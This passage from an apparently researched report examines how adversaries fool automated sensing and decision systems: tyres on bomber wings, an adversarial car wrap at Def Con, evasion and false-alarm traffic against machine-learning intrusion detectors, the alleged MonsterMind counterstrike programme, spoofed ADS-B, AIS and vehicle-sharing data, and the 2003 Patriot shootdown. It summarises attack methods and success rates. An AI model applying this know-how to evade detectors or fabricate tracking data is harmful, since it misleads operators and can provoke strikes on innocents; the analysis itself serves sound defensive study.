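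Her words in the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, are narrower. She called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something many computer vision models have difficulty with, and said soldiers should be able to relabel images and retrain a model themselves when an enemy changes its appearance. In that passage she did not name Russia, describe its intentions or give any measurements. A month later, DroneXL (2024) used the same quotation in reporting up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base. These articles rest on one remark, so they do not corroborate each other.

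SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained the tyres. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider’s Web*, the Russian military correspondent Yuri Kotenok wrote that officials used them to protect aircraft from drones, but that fits all of the explanations. Moore's position makes her a credible source on whether tyres disrupt vision models, but it is less clear that this was Russia's reason for using them or that they ever made a weapon miss. A seeker that compares a scene with stored images may not use a trained network, so fooling one would not show that tyres work against the software in newer drones.

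Any benefit may also be short-lived. Moore warned that if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar's view that models used in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often. Zhang and colleagues expect an adversarial attack to work only until the other side discovers it and retrains its model.

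### The raid of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, including Olenya. Ukraine said the drones hit more than 40 aircraft, according to Bondar's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by CSIS. Independent analysts could confirm fewer. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that satellite images showed 15 destroyed aircraft and drone footage showed up to 23 hit.

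Some of the targets had tyres on them. SOFX's *Footage from Operation “SpiderWeb” Shows Ukrainian Drones Striking Russian Tu-95s and A-50s* (2025) includes a still from the Ukrainian footage that shows a drone's view of a partly covered Tu-22 bomber. The Moscow Times (2025) also reported tyres on aircraft wings in the footage. The tyres did not stop the drones from finding these aircraft.

People controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, so the attack did not clearly test whether tyres confuse image recognition. A pilot watching the video could recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres. According to National Security Journal, Ukraine's security service said the drones combined autonomous algorithms with manual control. Bondar thinks software probably helped the pilots aim at weak points, but found no public confirmation that any drone completed its attack autonomously.

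Ukraine reportedly trained its drones' recognition software on Soviet-era bombers in a museum. The Council on Foreign Relations says the AI in such drones often consists of simple algorithms trained on very specific data. If the training pictures showed only bare aircraft, covering the aircraft with tyres might well have confused the software, but Ukrainian planners knew about the tyres and could have added them to the pictures. A useful test would compare how well a drone recognises covered and uncovered aircraft with no pilot correcting it.

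### A wrapped car at Def Con

In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen tested a detector already in commercial use. He covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a garish computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock, whose products read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris, but its software reportedly did not classify it as a car.

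Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, says that a reinforcement learning model, which improves by trial and error, made the patterns. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that Swearingen has published little about why they work. Outsiders had only his account of a single public test, and the video had not yet appeared when Carscoops reported the test. Repeated passes by the wrapped car and an identical unwrapped one, at different speeds and in different light, would provide stronger evidence.

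Bruce Schneier had warned a few days earlier about similar claims that clothing can confuse facial recognition. His *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argued that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing, and that even a tested pattern may fail after a software update.

If the result holds up, it would show that a pattern can hide a whole vehicle from a commercial detector that the pattern's designer does not control. It would be consistent with RAND's findings, because a roadside camera sees a passing car from close by and the wrap covered most of the vehicle. In war, such a conspicuous pattern could make the vehicle easier for people to spot.

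### Making a school bus look like a target

Amoroso and colleagues are more concerned about weapons attacking things they should not. They cite laboratory tests in which image-recognition networks misclassified a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, and a test in which researchers used a cheap projector to make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign. They argue that an enemy could exploit the same weakness to make an autonomous weapon fire on its own side or on civilians. They want human control as a fail-safe because a person would not make these mistakes.

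The ostrich is a poor example, because a weapon that misidentified a bus as an ostrich would presumably not attack it. The turtle is a better example, since the network identified it as a weapon, and so is the CHAI test, in which lettering made a drone's software identify an ordinary car as a police car. But the turtle was a small object photographed at close range, and the car was in a simulator. Neither result shows that a pattern on a real bus would mislead an airborne weapon.

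Some of the limits RAND described apply here too. From high altitude, a camera might not resolve a pattern on a bus. Paint does not give a bus the radar echo of a tank, so a second sensor, such as radar, could expose the error. But cheap drones may not have one. Those in the June 2025 raid cost $600 to $1,000 each and used ordinary webcams.

Other limits restrict attackers less when they create false targets than when they hide real ones. Zhang and colleagues ruled out very large patterns for moving vehicles but not for fixed sites, and a school or hospital roof is both large and fixed. Their calculation about video frames also favours the attacker here, as it does with false road signs. Under the same assumptions, a pattern that works in only 1 percent of frames would produce a false target every 3.3 seconds on average, so a weapon could attack within seconds unless it required several detections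 in a row.

The attacker would also need access to the protected object and a reason to want the other side to hit it. Possible reasons include provoking public outrage and causing the US to lose basing rights, a loss that concerned Senator Gallego's office. Amoroso and colleagues cite no case of such an attack in war.

In RAND's scenario, people review every detection before anyone acts on it, so someone would probably notice that the supposed target was a bus. Amoroso and colleagues want this fail-safe, but it could break down under the repeated false alarms that Comiter describes. A loitering munition that chooses its own targets has no reviewer, and if it carries only a camera, it also has no second sensor to catch the mistake.

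## Crafted traffic and automated cyber retaliation

Software that defends a computer network detects attacks by examining the packets that cross the network, and an adversary can send packets from anywhere in the world. The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. An analyst may dismiss it, or the software may cut off a connection. Critics of automated retaliation worry most that the software will attack the computer the packets seem to come from.

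### From packets to an alarm

A packet is a small block of data. Its header holds details such as the sender's and recipient's addresses, and its payload holds the content. Many intrusion detection systems group packets into flows. A flow is the series of packets that pass between the same two programs on the same two computers. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an intrusion detection system into monitoring, detection and response.

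In the monitoring stage, software reduces each flow to a list of numbers called features, which describe the number and length of its packets, the time between them and the speed of the flow. For example, the features of a flow with three 100-byte packets and one 500-byte packet, sent over two seconds, would include a count of 4 packets, a total of 800 bytes, an average length of 200 bytes, a maximum length of 500 bytes and a speed of 400 bytes a second. Two of the datasets that You and colleagues used have 76 features for each flow. The detector usually works from these features alone.

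In the detection stage, a signature-based system compares the traffic with written descriptions of known attacks, while a learned detector learns from example traffic instead. One common kind is a classifier, which engineers train on flows labelled as harmless or hostile. Another is an anomaly detector, which they train only on harmless traffic. It compresses each flow's features and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar traffic less accurately than familiar traffic, and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a set threshold.

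Learned detectors can catch attacks that nobody has written a signature for. According to Pekar, Plný and Hynek (2026) in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, these include attacks hidden in encrypted traffic, because encryption leaves packet lengths and timing visible. Learned detectors also raise more false alarms, which *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) links to alert fatigue among analysts. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic, so operators have to choose a balance.

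### Why traffic is harder to alter than a picture

An attacker can change any pixel in a digital image without affecting the others, but the features of a flow depend on one another. In the example above, an attacker who wants to raise the average packet length from 200 to 250 bytes without adding packets must send 200 more bytes. This raises the total to 1,000 bytes and, over the same two seconds, the speed to 500 bytes a second. A list of features with the new average but the old count and total describes a flow that cannot exist.

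Some published attacks change a detector's input features directly, and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns that such changes may not correspond to packets anyone could send. A high success rate in such a study may therefore not predict success on a real network.

Packets also have to follow the rules of their protocol. One common type of header, described by You and colleagues, is 20 to 60 bytes long and can grow only in steps of four bytes. Traffic that is part of a real attack must also still work after the changes. For example, a flood meant to overwhelm a server has to stay fast, and an attack that ties up a server with slow, incomplete requests has to stay slow.

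A black-box attacker also needs feedback from the detector. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that sending many test messages to get this feedback can set off alarms.

In other respects, traffic is easier for an attacker to work with than a printed pattern. A road sign has to look normal to drivers, but hardly anyone examines raw packets by eye. You and colleagues argue that altered traffic needs to be valid much more than it needs to resemble the original. Crafted traffic also doesn't have to survive a printer, a camera and changing light. The bytes normally arrive exactly as the attacker sent them, though network delays can change their timing.

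### Attacks that avoid an alarm

Most research on fooling intrusion detectors concerns evasion, a hiding attack in which hostile traffic passes as harmless. A method developed by You and colleagues alters one packet at a time and recalculates the flow's features after each change, to try to respect the constraints. It uses reinforcement learning, with a score that rises when the detector becomes more likely to call the flow harmless and falls when the flow's speed or packet lengths move too far from those of the original attack.

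Tests of the method covered six detectors and five kinds of attack from public datasets. On average, 92.78 percent of the hostile flows that a detector had originally caught passed as harmless after the changes. Across the 30 combinations of detector and attack, this share ranged from 87.4 to 96.9 percent. More complex detectors were no safer. The most elaborate neural network missed 95.8 percent on average, while a random forest, an older method that combines many simple decision trees, missed 90.1 percent.

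These figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. You and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector's design or features. But their program trained for 4,000 rounds using the detector's probabilities and the same flow features the detector received, and a real intruder would rarely have either. They also judged whether an attack still worked by comparing its traffic with the original, not by launching it against a target. When they disguised password guessing to get past one detector, its speed differed from the original by 76 percent on average, which could matter for an attack that depends on guessing quickly.

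The paper's abstract lists a 2019 dataset of flooding attacks, but the reported results come from NSL-KDD, which derives from traffic simulated in the late 1990s.

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports a similar black-box attack, again using valid traffic, on detectors for networks of connected devices. An extra software layer that checked for altered traffic caught most of it.

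### Attacks that cause one

Evasion lets a real intruder in without raising an alarm, so it doesn't trigger an automated weapon. Creating a false threat requires an appearing attack, in which harmless traffic sets off an alarm. Researchers have studied appearing attacks much less than evasion. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) think one reason is that people in the field tend to treat "adversarial example" and "attack packet" as the same thing.

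Ahsan and Liu studied factory networks, where sensors report readings such as temperature using a protocol called MQTT. They altered ordinary sensor messages in ways the protocol allows. The messages still carried relevant readings and did no damage, but machine-learning detectors classified them as attacks. The success rate ranged from 80.19 to 100 percent, depending on the detector. The attack was black-box and needed no optimisation.

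Ahsan and Liu found that the altered messages fell outside the familiar range of harmless traffic and overlapped with a class of real attacks in the detectors' internal representation. The result is surprising because the detectors had classified the unaltered messages as harmless with almost complete confidence. Their confidence on ordinary traffic did not predict how they would treat slightly unusual traffic. The result is also surprising because about a fifth of the harmless packets in the most widely used dataset for such networks use MQTT, and none of the fourteen kinds of attack do, so one would expect a detector trained on it to treat nearly anything in that protocol as safe.

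The attacker must already control one device on the network. Ahsan and Liu measured the damage to people's time, estimating that even a small share of false alarms could raise the delay in investigating real ones from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day. Training the detectors on the crafted messages removed the error but made them much worse at recognising several kinds of real attack.

False alarms can do more direct harm if the software blocks traffic automatically. *NetDiffuser* (2026) notes that a detector tricked into blocking harmless traffic may cut off the network's own users, which is the aim of a denial-of-service attack.

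Ahsan and Liu consider signature-based systems much harder to trigger in this way, because a slightly altered harmless message remains far from any written signature. They are right about slight alterations, but an attacker can also send packets that imitate a known attack closely enough to match its signature. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) calls this alert flooding and warns that it leaves analysts unable to tell real attacks from false ones. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) reports that the FBI warned in March 2001 about Stick, a then unreleased program that automated the technique.

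### Ten attacks among ten million flows

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones even when no adversary is trying to cause them. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless flows. The detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones.

> true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
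>
> false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.00001 ≈ 100
>
> share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9 percent

A detector that sounds almost perfect is thus wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms, because attacks are so rare. Harmless flows outnumber them by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless flows produces more alarms than the attacks do. Overlooking the base rate, or how common attacks are to begin with, is called the base-rate fallacy. *APHRODITE*, a design for reducing false alarms, cites a paper by Axelsson on the problem this fallacy causes for intrusion detection.

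A detector that raises 100 false alarms a day among 10 million flows can be accurate enough for blocking but far too inaccurate for retaliation. If the software only blocks the flows it flags, its mistakes will inconvenience a few people, but if it strikes back at the source of each one, it will attack about 100 innocent computers a day.

Cutting the detector's false-alarm rate by a factor of 100 would leave about one false alarm a day, and 91 percent of alarms would be real. This assumes that false alarms are accidents caused by harmless traffic at a steady rate. An adversary who can trigger them at will controls how many there are. Suppose someone sends 10,000 crafted flows, a thousandth of the day's traffic, and 80 percent of them raise an alarm. That percentage is close to the lowest success rate Ahsan and Liu report, though theirs applies to a single protocol and may not carry over to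 other traffic.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, no adversary | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Improved detector, no adversary | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| Original detector, crafted flows | 9.9 | 8,100 | 0.12% |
| Improved detector, crafted flows | 9.9 | 8,001 | 0.12% |

The hundredfold improvement makes almost no difference once the crafted flows arrive. Tests that measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would not show this.

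Requiring two detectors to agree has the same problem, because an attacker can look for traffic that sets off both, and adversarial examples often transfer between models. Two detectors that each wrongly flag one harmless flow in 100,000 would both flag the same one about once in 1,000 days, but only if their errors were independent.

Someone who wants to provoke retaliation needs only one false alarm, if it comes at a tense moment and the attack seems to come from the right country. The improved detector may even make this easier. Once its operators learn that nine in ten of its alarms are real, they would have more reason to trust every alarm, including the crafted one, and to let the detector act alone.

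Research on reducing false alarms often sets this problem aside. *BARS* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who uses known kinds of attack and does not adapt to the detector, on the grounds that most hostile traffic belongs to known families. This is reasonable for a company facing everyday crime, but a government that wants its rival to hit the wrong target would not limit itself this way.

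### The MonsterMind allegation

The best-known account of software that retaliates automatically comes from Edward Snowden. In August 2014 *Wired* published an article by James Bamford, based on interviews with Snowden in Moscow, about a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) programme called MonsterMind. According to *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks and would be able to retaliate without human involvement.

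Snowden's main objection was that attackers often route their traffic through other countries or disguise where it comes from. Someone in China could make an attack appear to originate in Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, and little public evidence has emerged since. The Associated Press described the programme as "in the works", while The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* said that the agency had already developed the software. AFP, in SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, attributed the disclosure to a leaked document, whereas the Associated Press attributed it to the interviews. These reports all derive from the same article, so they add no independent confirmation. Three years later, Kerstin Vignard still described the programme as Snowden's allegation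 in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

Snowden was also more guarded on camera. In a June 2014 interview, published as a transcript by PBS, Bamford asked him about the possibility that US agencies would automate return fire. Snowden declined to answer that part of the question and discussed the danger using a hypothetical system instead. MonsterMind is therefore best treated as a specific allegation from a person with inside access. The programme's final design, and even its existence as a working system, remain unconfirmed.

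Some specialists doubted at the time that MonsterMind would strike back. David Swift of the security company Securonix told TechNewsWorld's *Snowden Blows NSA’s MonsterMind* that Snowden's wording suggested software that cuts off connections from an address, since attacking the address directly would be illegal in most cases. That reading doesn't fit well with the phrase "shooting back", although losing its connection could also harm a hospital. Swift was more worried about accuracy. He called an automated response to unknown attacks "a recipe for denial of service", because a sudden rise in traffic to a streaming service might look like an attack.

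In *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (Duck of Minerva, 2014), Heather Roff questioned the purpose of a counterstrike. She had no objection to automatic blocking, but argued that if software can stop an attack at the border, there is no good reason to hit back without human oversight. She added that the laws of war limit attacks to military objectives, and that a program cannot determine in advance how much force a future situation will justify. Roff wrote as though the NSA were already using Monstermind, which goes beyond the evidence, but her argument applies to any system of this kind.

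The usual argument for automation is speed. Darren Hayes of Pace University told TechNewsWorld that attacks happen too fast for defenders to do without it. Speed is a strong reason to automate blocking but a much weaker reason to automate retaliation, because a successful block removes most of the urgency. The hardest case for Roff's argument is a flood of traffic so large that it fills the victim's connection before any local filter can act. Even then, the victim can ask its internet provider to discard the traffic before it reaches that connection.

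### An attack that never happened, or one by somebody else

Snowden's examples in the PBS interview involve errors of detection and errors of attribution. In one, the software mistakes a diagnostic message from a hospital for an attack. In another, a Chinese hacker attacks the United States through an Iranian computer. The software correctly detects the attack, but the counterstrike hits Iran. He also imagines an independent hacker working from a government office. The software traces the attack to the right building but wrongly attributes it to the government, which did not order it.

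Even a detector that never raised a false alarm could direct a counterstrike at an innocent country, because recognising an attack and identifying the attacker require different evidence. Features such as packet length and timing may show that a flow is hostile, but the source address shows at most which computer sent the packets. If the sender needs no reply, that address may be forged. If an intruder has taken over a machine in another country, the address is genuine but doesn't identify the attacker.

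Checking the address therefore does not solve the problem. Message authentication does not solve it either, because it can confirm which machine sent a message but not who was controlling that machine. CIO reported Bruce Schneier's warning that retaliation, automated or not, may hit machines that attackers have compromised. These machines can belong to people who are themselves victims.

Identifying the attacker usually requires tracing the attack from one machine to the next, often through countries that have no obligation to help. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction within a system in advance was impractical and probably unconstitutional, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

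In February 1998, as the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators took several weeks to find that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. An automatic counterstrike would have hit the provider in the Emirates.

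Attackers have also planted false evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces resembling the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers later showed that some of these were forged, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The false clues were in the malware's code rather than in network traffic, so they were meant for human analysts. People can also be misled about the source of an attack, but in this case they had time to find the mistake.

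### What is public about automated response in 2026

Automatic blocking is common. You and colleagues describe response as the third stage of a typical intrusion detection system, and Pekar and colleagues cover both systems that prevent intrusions and systems that only detect them. Vignard wrote in 2017 that automated responses to network threats were already too fast for people to observe or control in real time. Many organisations still leave the decision to people. In the operations centre that Ahsan and Liu modelled, the detector sends its alerts to analysts, who investigate them by hand. No general rule sets when a person must approve a block, and each organisation can decide that based on how much harm a mistaken block would do.

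Much less is public about automatic attacks. Programs have shown some of the necessary skills in controlled settings. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, machines patched flaws in their own software within seconds while searching for flaws in their opponents'. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that militaries will inevitably develop agents that plan and carry out cyber operations by themselves, and that experts on military AI have neglected the danger. This is a forecast, and no public evidence establishes that any country has given software the authority to retaliate. A government with such a system would have good reason to keep it secret, since an adversary who knew how it worked could try to trigger it.

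The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not settle at what point a person must approve a cyber counterstrike. According to people familiar with the drafting whom Vignard cites, the original 2012 version excluded them because the Pentagon urgently needed a policy on robotic weapons, and dealing with the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed it. The US government approves offensive cyber operations through a separate process, which it revised in a classified memorandum in 2018. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether US rules require a person to approve every counterstrike, or what evidence about the attack's source that person must see first.

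## False objects in shared tracking data

Air-defence batteries, warships and some experimental cars act on objects that other machines report by radio or over a network, as well as those they detect themselves. These reports can alert a battery to an aircraft beyond its own radar's horizon, or a car to a pedestrian behind a lorry. The receiving machine often can't check the reports, so anyone able to send them can describe an object that doesn't exist.

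### From a report to a decision

A report usually contains an identity, a position, a speed, a heading and a time. The receiving software first checks whether the report matches a track it already holds. Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres a second and reports every half second. The software predicts that the next report will come from 125 metres further along the same course. If it accepts anything within 100 metres of that point, a report 60 metres off will update the track, while a report 5 kilometres away will start a new one.

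The software then classifies the track. An air-defence system compares its speed, height and course with those of known threats. It may also send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). A car's software predicts whether the object will cross its path. The result goes to the person or program that decides whether to fire or brake.

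A false report can open a track for an object that does not exist, give a real object a false identity, or move an existing track away from the object's true position. In the example above, reports that each put the aircraft another 50 metres to one side would all pass the 100-metre test. If no accurate report contradicted them, they would move the track 6 kilometres in a minute.

A false object report is correctly formatted and plausible, and the software processes it as designed. Unlike an adversarial example, it does not depend on a weakness in a trained model. To detect it, the receiver has to verify who sent it or compare it with an independent observation.

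### Aircraft and drones that are not there

Airliners use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) to broadcast their position and velocity by radio twice a second and their identity every five seconds. The messages contain no proof of who sent them. According to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), a receiver cannot tell an injected message about a non-existent aircraft from an authentic one at the level of the radio link. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) points out that, because of the same weakness, a sender can deny having sent a false message, which makes liability impossible to establish.

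An attacker can make a false aircraft appear to a ground station or to other aircraft. A controller whose radar also covers the area may notice that the false aircraft returns no echo. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a trained detector for false broadcasts aimed at ground stations. The detector's designers transmitted false messages inside a shielded chamber, a much simpler setting than busy airspace.

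Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close, so a false aircraft can lead directly to a manoeuvre. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) presents wireless attacks on this system. MITRE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, confirms that false location data can put fake aircraft on cockpit displays and may trigger unwanted instructions. Researchers who simulated attacks on the standardised code of ACAS X, the next generation of TCAS, triggered an alert in 44 percent of cases, and in 79 percent when the aircraft was at a lower altitude. An alert changed the aircraft's altitude by an average of 590 feet.

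Something similar happened in real air traffic on 1 March 2025, when ten aircraft near Washington National Airport received collision alerts over about three hours and three had to abandon their landings. No pilot could see the aircraft reported in the alerts. In *Unknown Target*, Longo (2026) analysed the event as possibly the first real attack on collision avoidance. But at a hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment nearby. The incident is good evidence that false objects can disrupt landings, though it does little to show that anyone has done this on purpose.

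Some drones use the same broadcasts to avoid collisions automatically. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes how an attacker can make a false aircraft appear to either the drone or its command centre. It also warns that an enemy could appear to the ground station as an ally. A false friendly identity works as a hiding attack against a weapon because it protects a real target from fire.

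US rules also require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, a system known as Remote ID, so that the police and others can tell whose they are. The rules do not require a digital signature, so someone can fake a drone's identity for the same reason they can fake an airliner. A search for the operator could then lead to the wrong person.

### Warships on the map

Ships broadcast their positions through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Public websites collect these broadcasts and show the positions on maps. In February 2021, nine Swedish warships appeared on AIS to be on manoeuvres, and the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false.

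Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts then looked for other cases. They found a pattern that distinguished the Swedish messages from real broadcasts and searched a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had track segments with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

The analysts compared the suspicious tracks of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same times. None of the ships was at the position its track gave. When the same ships sent normal broadcasts, the images always showed a vessel in the right place. The *Bruce C. Heezen*, a US survey ship 100 metres long, was missing from an image that clearly showed two trawlers of 27 and 35 metres near its supposed position.

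This is strong evidence for the 15 ships. The other cases rest mainly on the pattern, though some of those tracks were also very unlikely. The total could be too low as well, because the search would have missed any forger whose messages lacked the pattern.

Nobody has established who made the tracks or how they got into the data. Receivers on land reported them, but satellites did not. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, reported a position near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away and far out of range. At least some of the false positions may therefore have been inserted directly into the data feeds without being broadcast by radio. If so, the false warships would have appeared in the compiled data but not on the displays of ships in the area. In a later case, Global Fishing Watch found that four oil tankers had themselves broadcast false tracks placing them in the Black Sea in February 2023,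 when they were hundreds of miles away.

Some of the false warship tracks could have been dangerous. Confirmed and suspected false track segments showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian territorial waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa to the naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, but witnesses and a live webcam placed both ships in port at Odesa. A few days later, *Defender* did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path.

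Global Fishing Watch warns that a false track like this could be used to justify an attack. The danger comes from people who believe the track or want a pretext. A navy would be reckless to let a weapon fire based on data from a public website, and nothing about these cases suggests that one did.

### Fabricated objects between cars

Researchers have measured the effect of false reports most fully in cars, because they can simulate the whole process from report to braking. In cooperative perception, nearby cars share what their sensors detect so that each can see past obstacles. They can share raw lidar points, boxes around detected objects, or feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the points before it produces the boxes. Companies have tested such systems on roads, but the published attacks concern research software.

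Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested attacks on all three. They used 300 simulated traffic scenarios to test adding a false car and 300 to test removing a real one. Each scenario lasted ten frames and involved three to five connected cars, one of them the attacker's. The false or removed car was always within 30 metres of the victim.

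| What the cars share | Attack | False car added | Real car removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished boxes | Plain false report | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Raw lidar points | Simulated laser reflections | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | Numbers optimised against the model | 90.0% | 99.3% |

The percentages are shares of scenarios. The standard for added cars was somewhat lenient, because any overlap between the detected box and the intended position counted as a success.

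Simply sending false data was enough to add a nonexistent car to the final results, but it almost never removed a real one. The victim combines the boxes it receives from all participants, so a real car stays in the results as long as one honest participant reports it. Similarly, when a car remembers road signs, showing it a false sign is more likely to work than hiding a real one.

Simple falsification also rarely hid a car in the raw data. When the attacker replaced the lidar points on the car with points on the ground, as if the road were empty, the car disappeared in only 5 percent of cases. Shapes optimised to escape the detector raised this to 17 percent, and denser, better-placed points accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Erasing an object that others can see therefore usually requires an attack on the model itself, although false data can invent an object with little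 effort.

Message authentication would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the attacker has valid credentials and falsifies the data before the car signs and sends it.

The team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and then added the attacks to the recordings. In one, the victim was turning right at a green light when a false car seemed to cross its path. The false car appeared in 76 percent of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo software stopped to give way. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for 45 frames. The car became visible in the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid it, and the software reported a collision, which happened only in the replay.

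To catch such attacks, the team had cars exchange maps of free and occupied space and look for contradictions. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5 percent, but its detailed results for the simulated scenarios range from 81 to 84 percent.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a later attack that avoids large contradictions. It leaves real cars in the scene but shifts their apparent position by at most half a metre in each frame. The true and false boxes overlap so much that the map comparison caught only 5 to 13 percent of these attacks.

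Later stages of the software amplify small shifts. A shift of half a metre per frame produced an error of about 1.4 metres in the track. The prediction software, which extends the track two seconds ahead, turned that into an average error of 3 to 5 metres. A car that stays in its own lane can then seem about to cut in front of the victim.

In simulated traffic recordings, the car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in 19 to 50 percent of scenarios, depending on the model and how much the attacker knew. The researchers treat this as close enough to trigger emergency braking. In recordings from real vehicles, the rate was 7 to 11 percent, so the abstract's "up to 50%" applies to simulated data.

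The researchers then used the CARLA simulator to test how the victim would react. In 12 runs on clear roads, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear closer to the victim's lane, and the victim braked unnecessarily in nine of them. It lost about half its speed within a second on average. In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle blocked part of the lane, and the attack made it appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in four of these runs, and in the worst case it was 0.1 seconds from impact. A check the researchers designed flagged all 22 runs but caught only 49 to 84 percent of attacks in the traffic recordings.

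This attack shifts a car's reported position by half a metre, which looks like an ordinary error because an uncompromised sensor could be off by as much. To send the false position through a feature map, the attacker has to optimise the map's numbers against the victim's perception model. Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume white-box access to that model, on the grounds that connected cars often run the same one and an attacker can study the copy in their own car. Attacks designed on one predictor also worked on another, so the attacker did not always need the victim's prediction software.

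### The Patriot and the Tornado

Militaries publish no comparable measurements for weapons. The closest public evidence is an accident early in the Iraq war, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait on 22 March 2003. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. It describes these events:

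1. **The aircraft.** The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, following the published procedures for speed and height. Ground crew had checked its IFF equipment before departure. The equipment later failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit may have given no warning.
2. **The track.** The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system tracked the Tornado as it began its descent. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.
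3. **The query.** The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. Its equipment for the encrypted form of IFF was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used.
4. **The decision.** The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew had about one minute to decide.
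5. **The shot.** The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

This was a misclassification rather than an attack, since the Tornado was real and nobody had tampered with the data. The board found that the crew had followed their rules, but it criticised the rules and the classification criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

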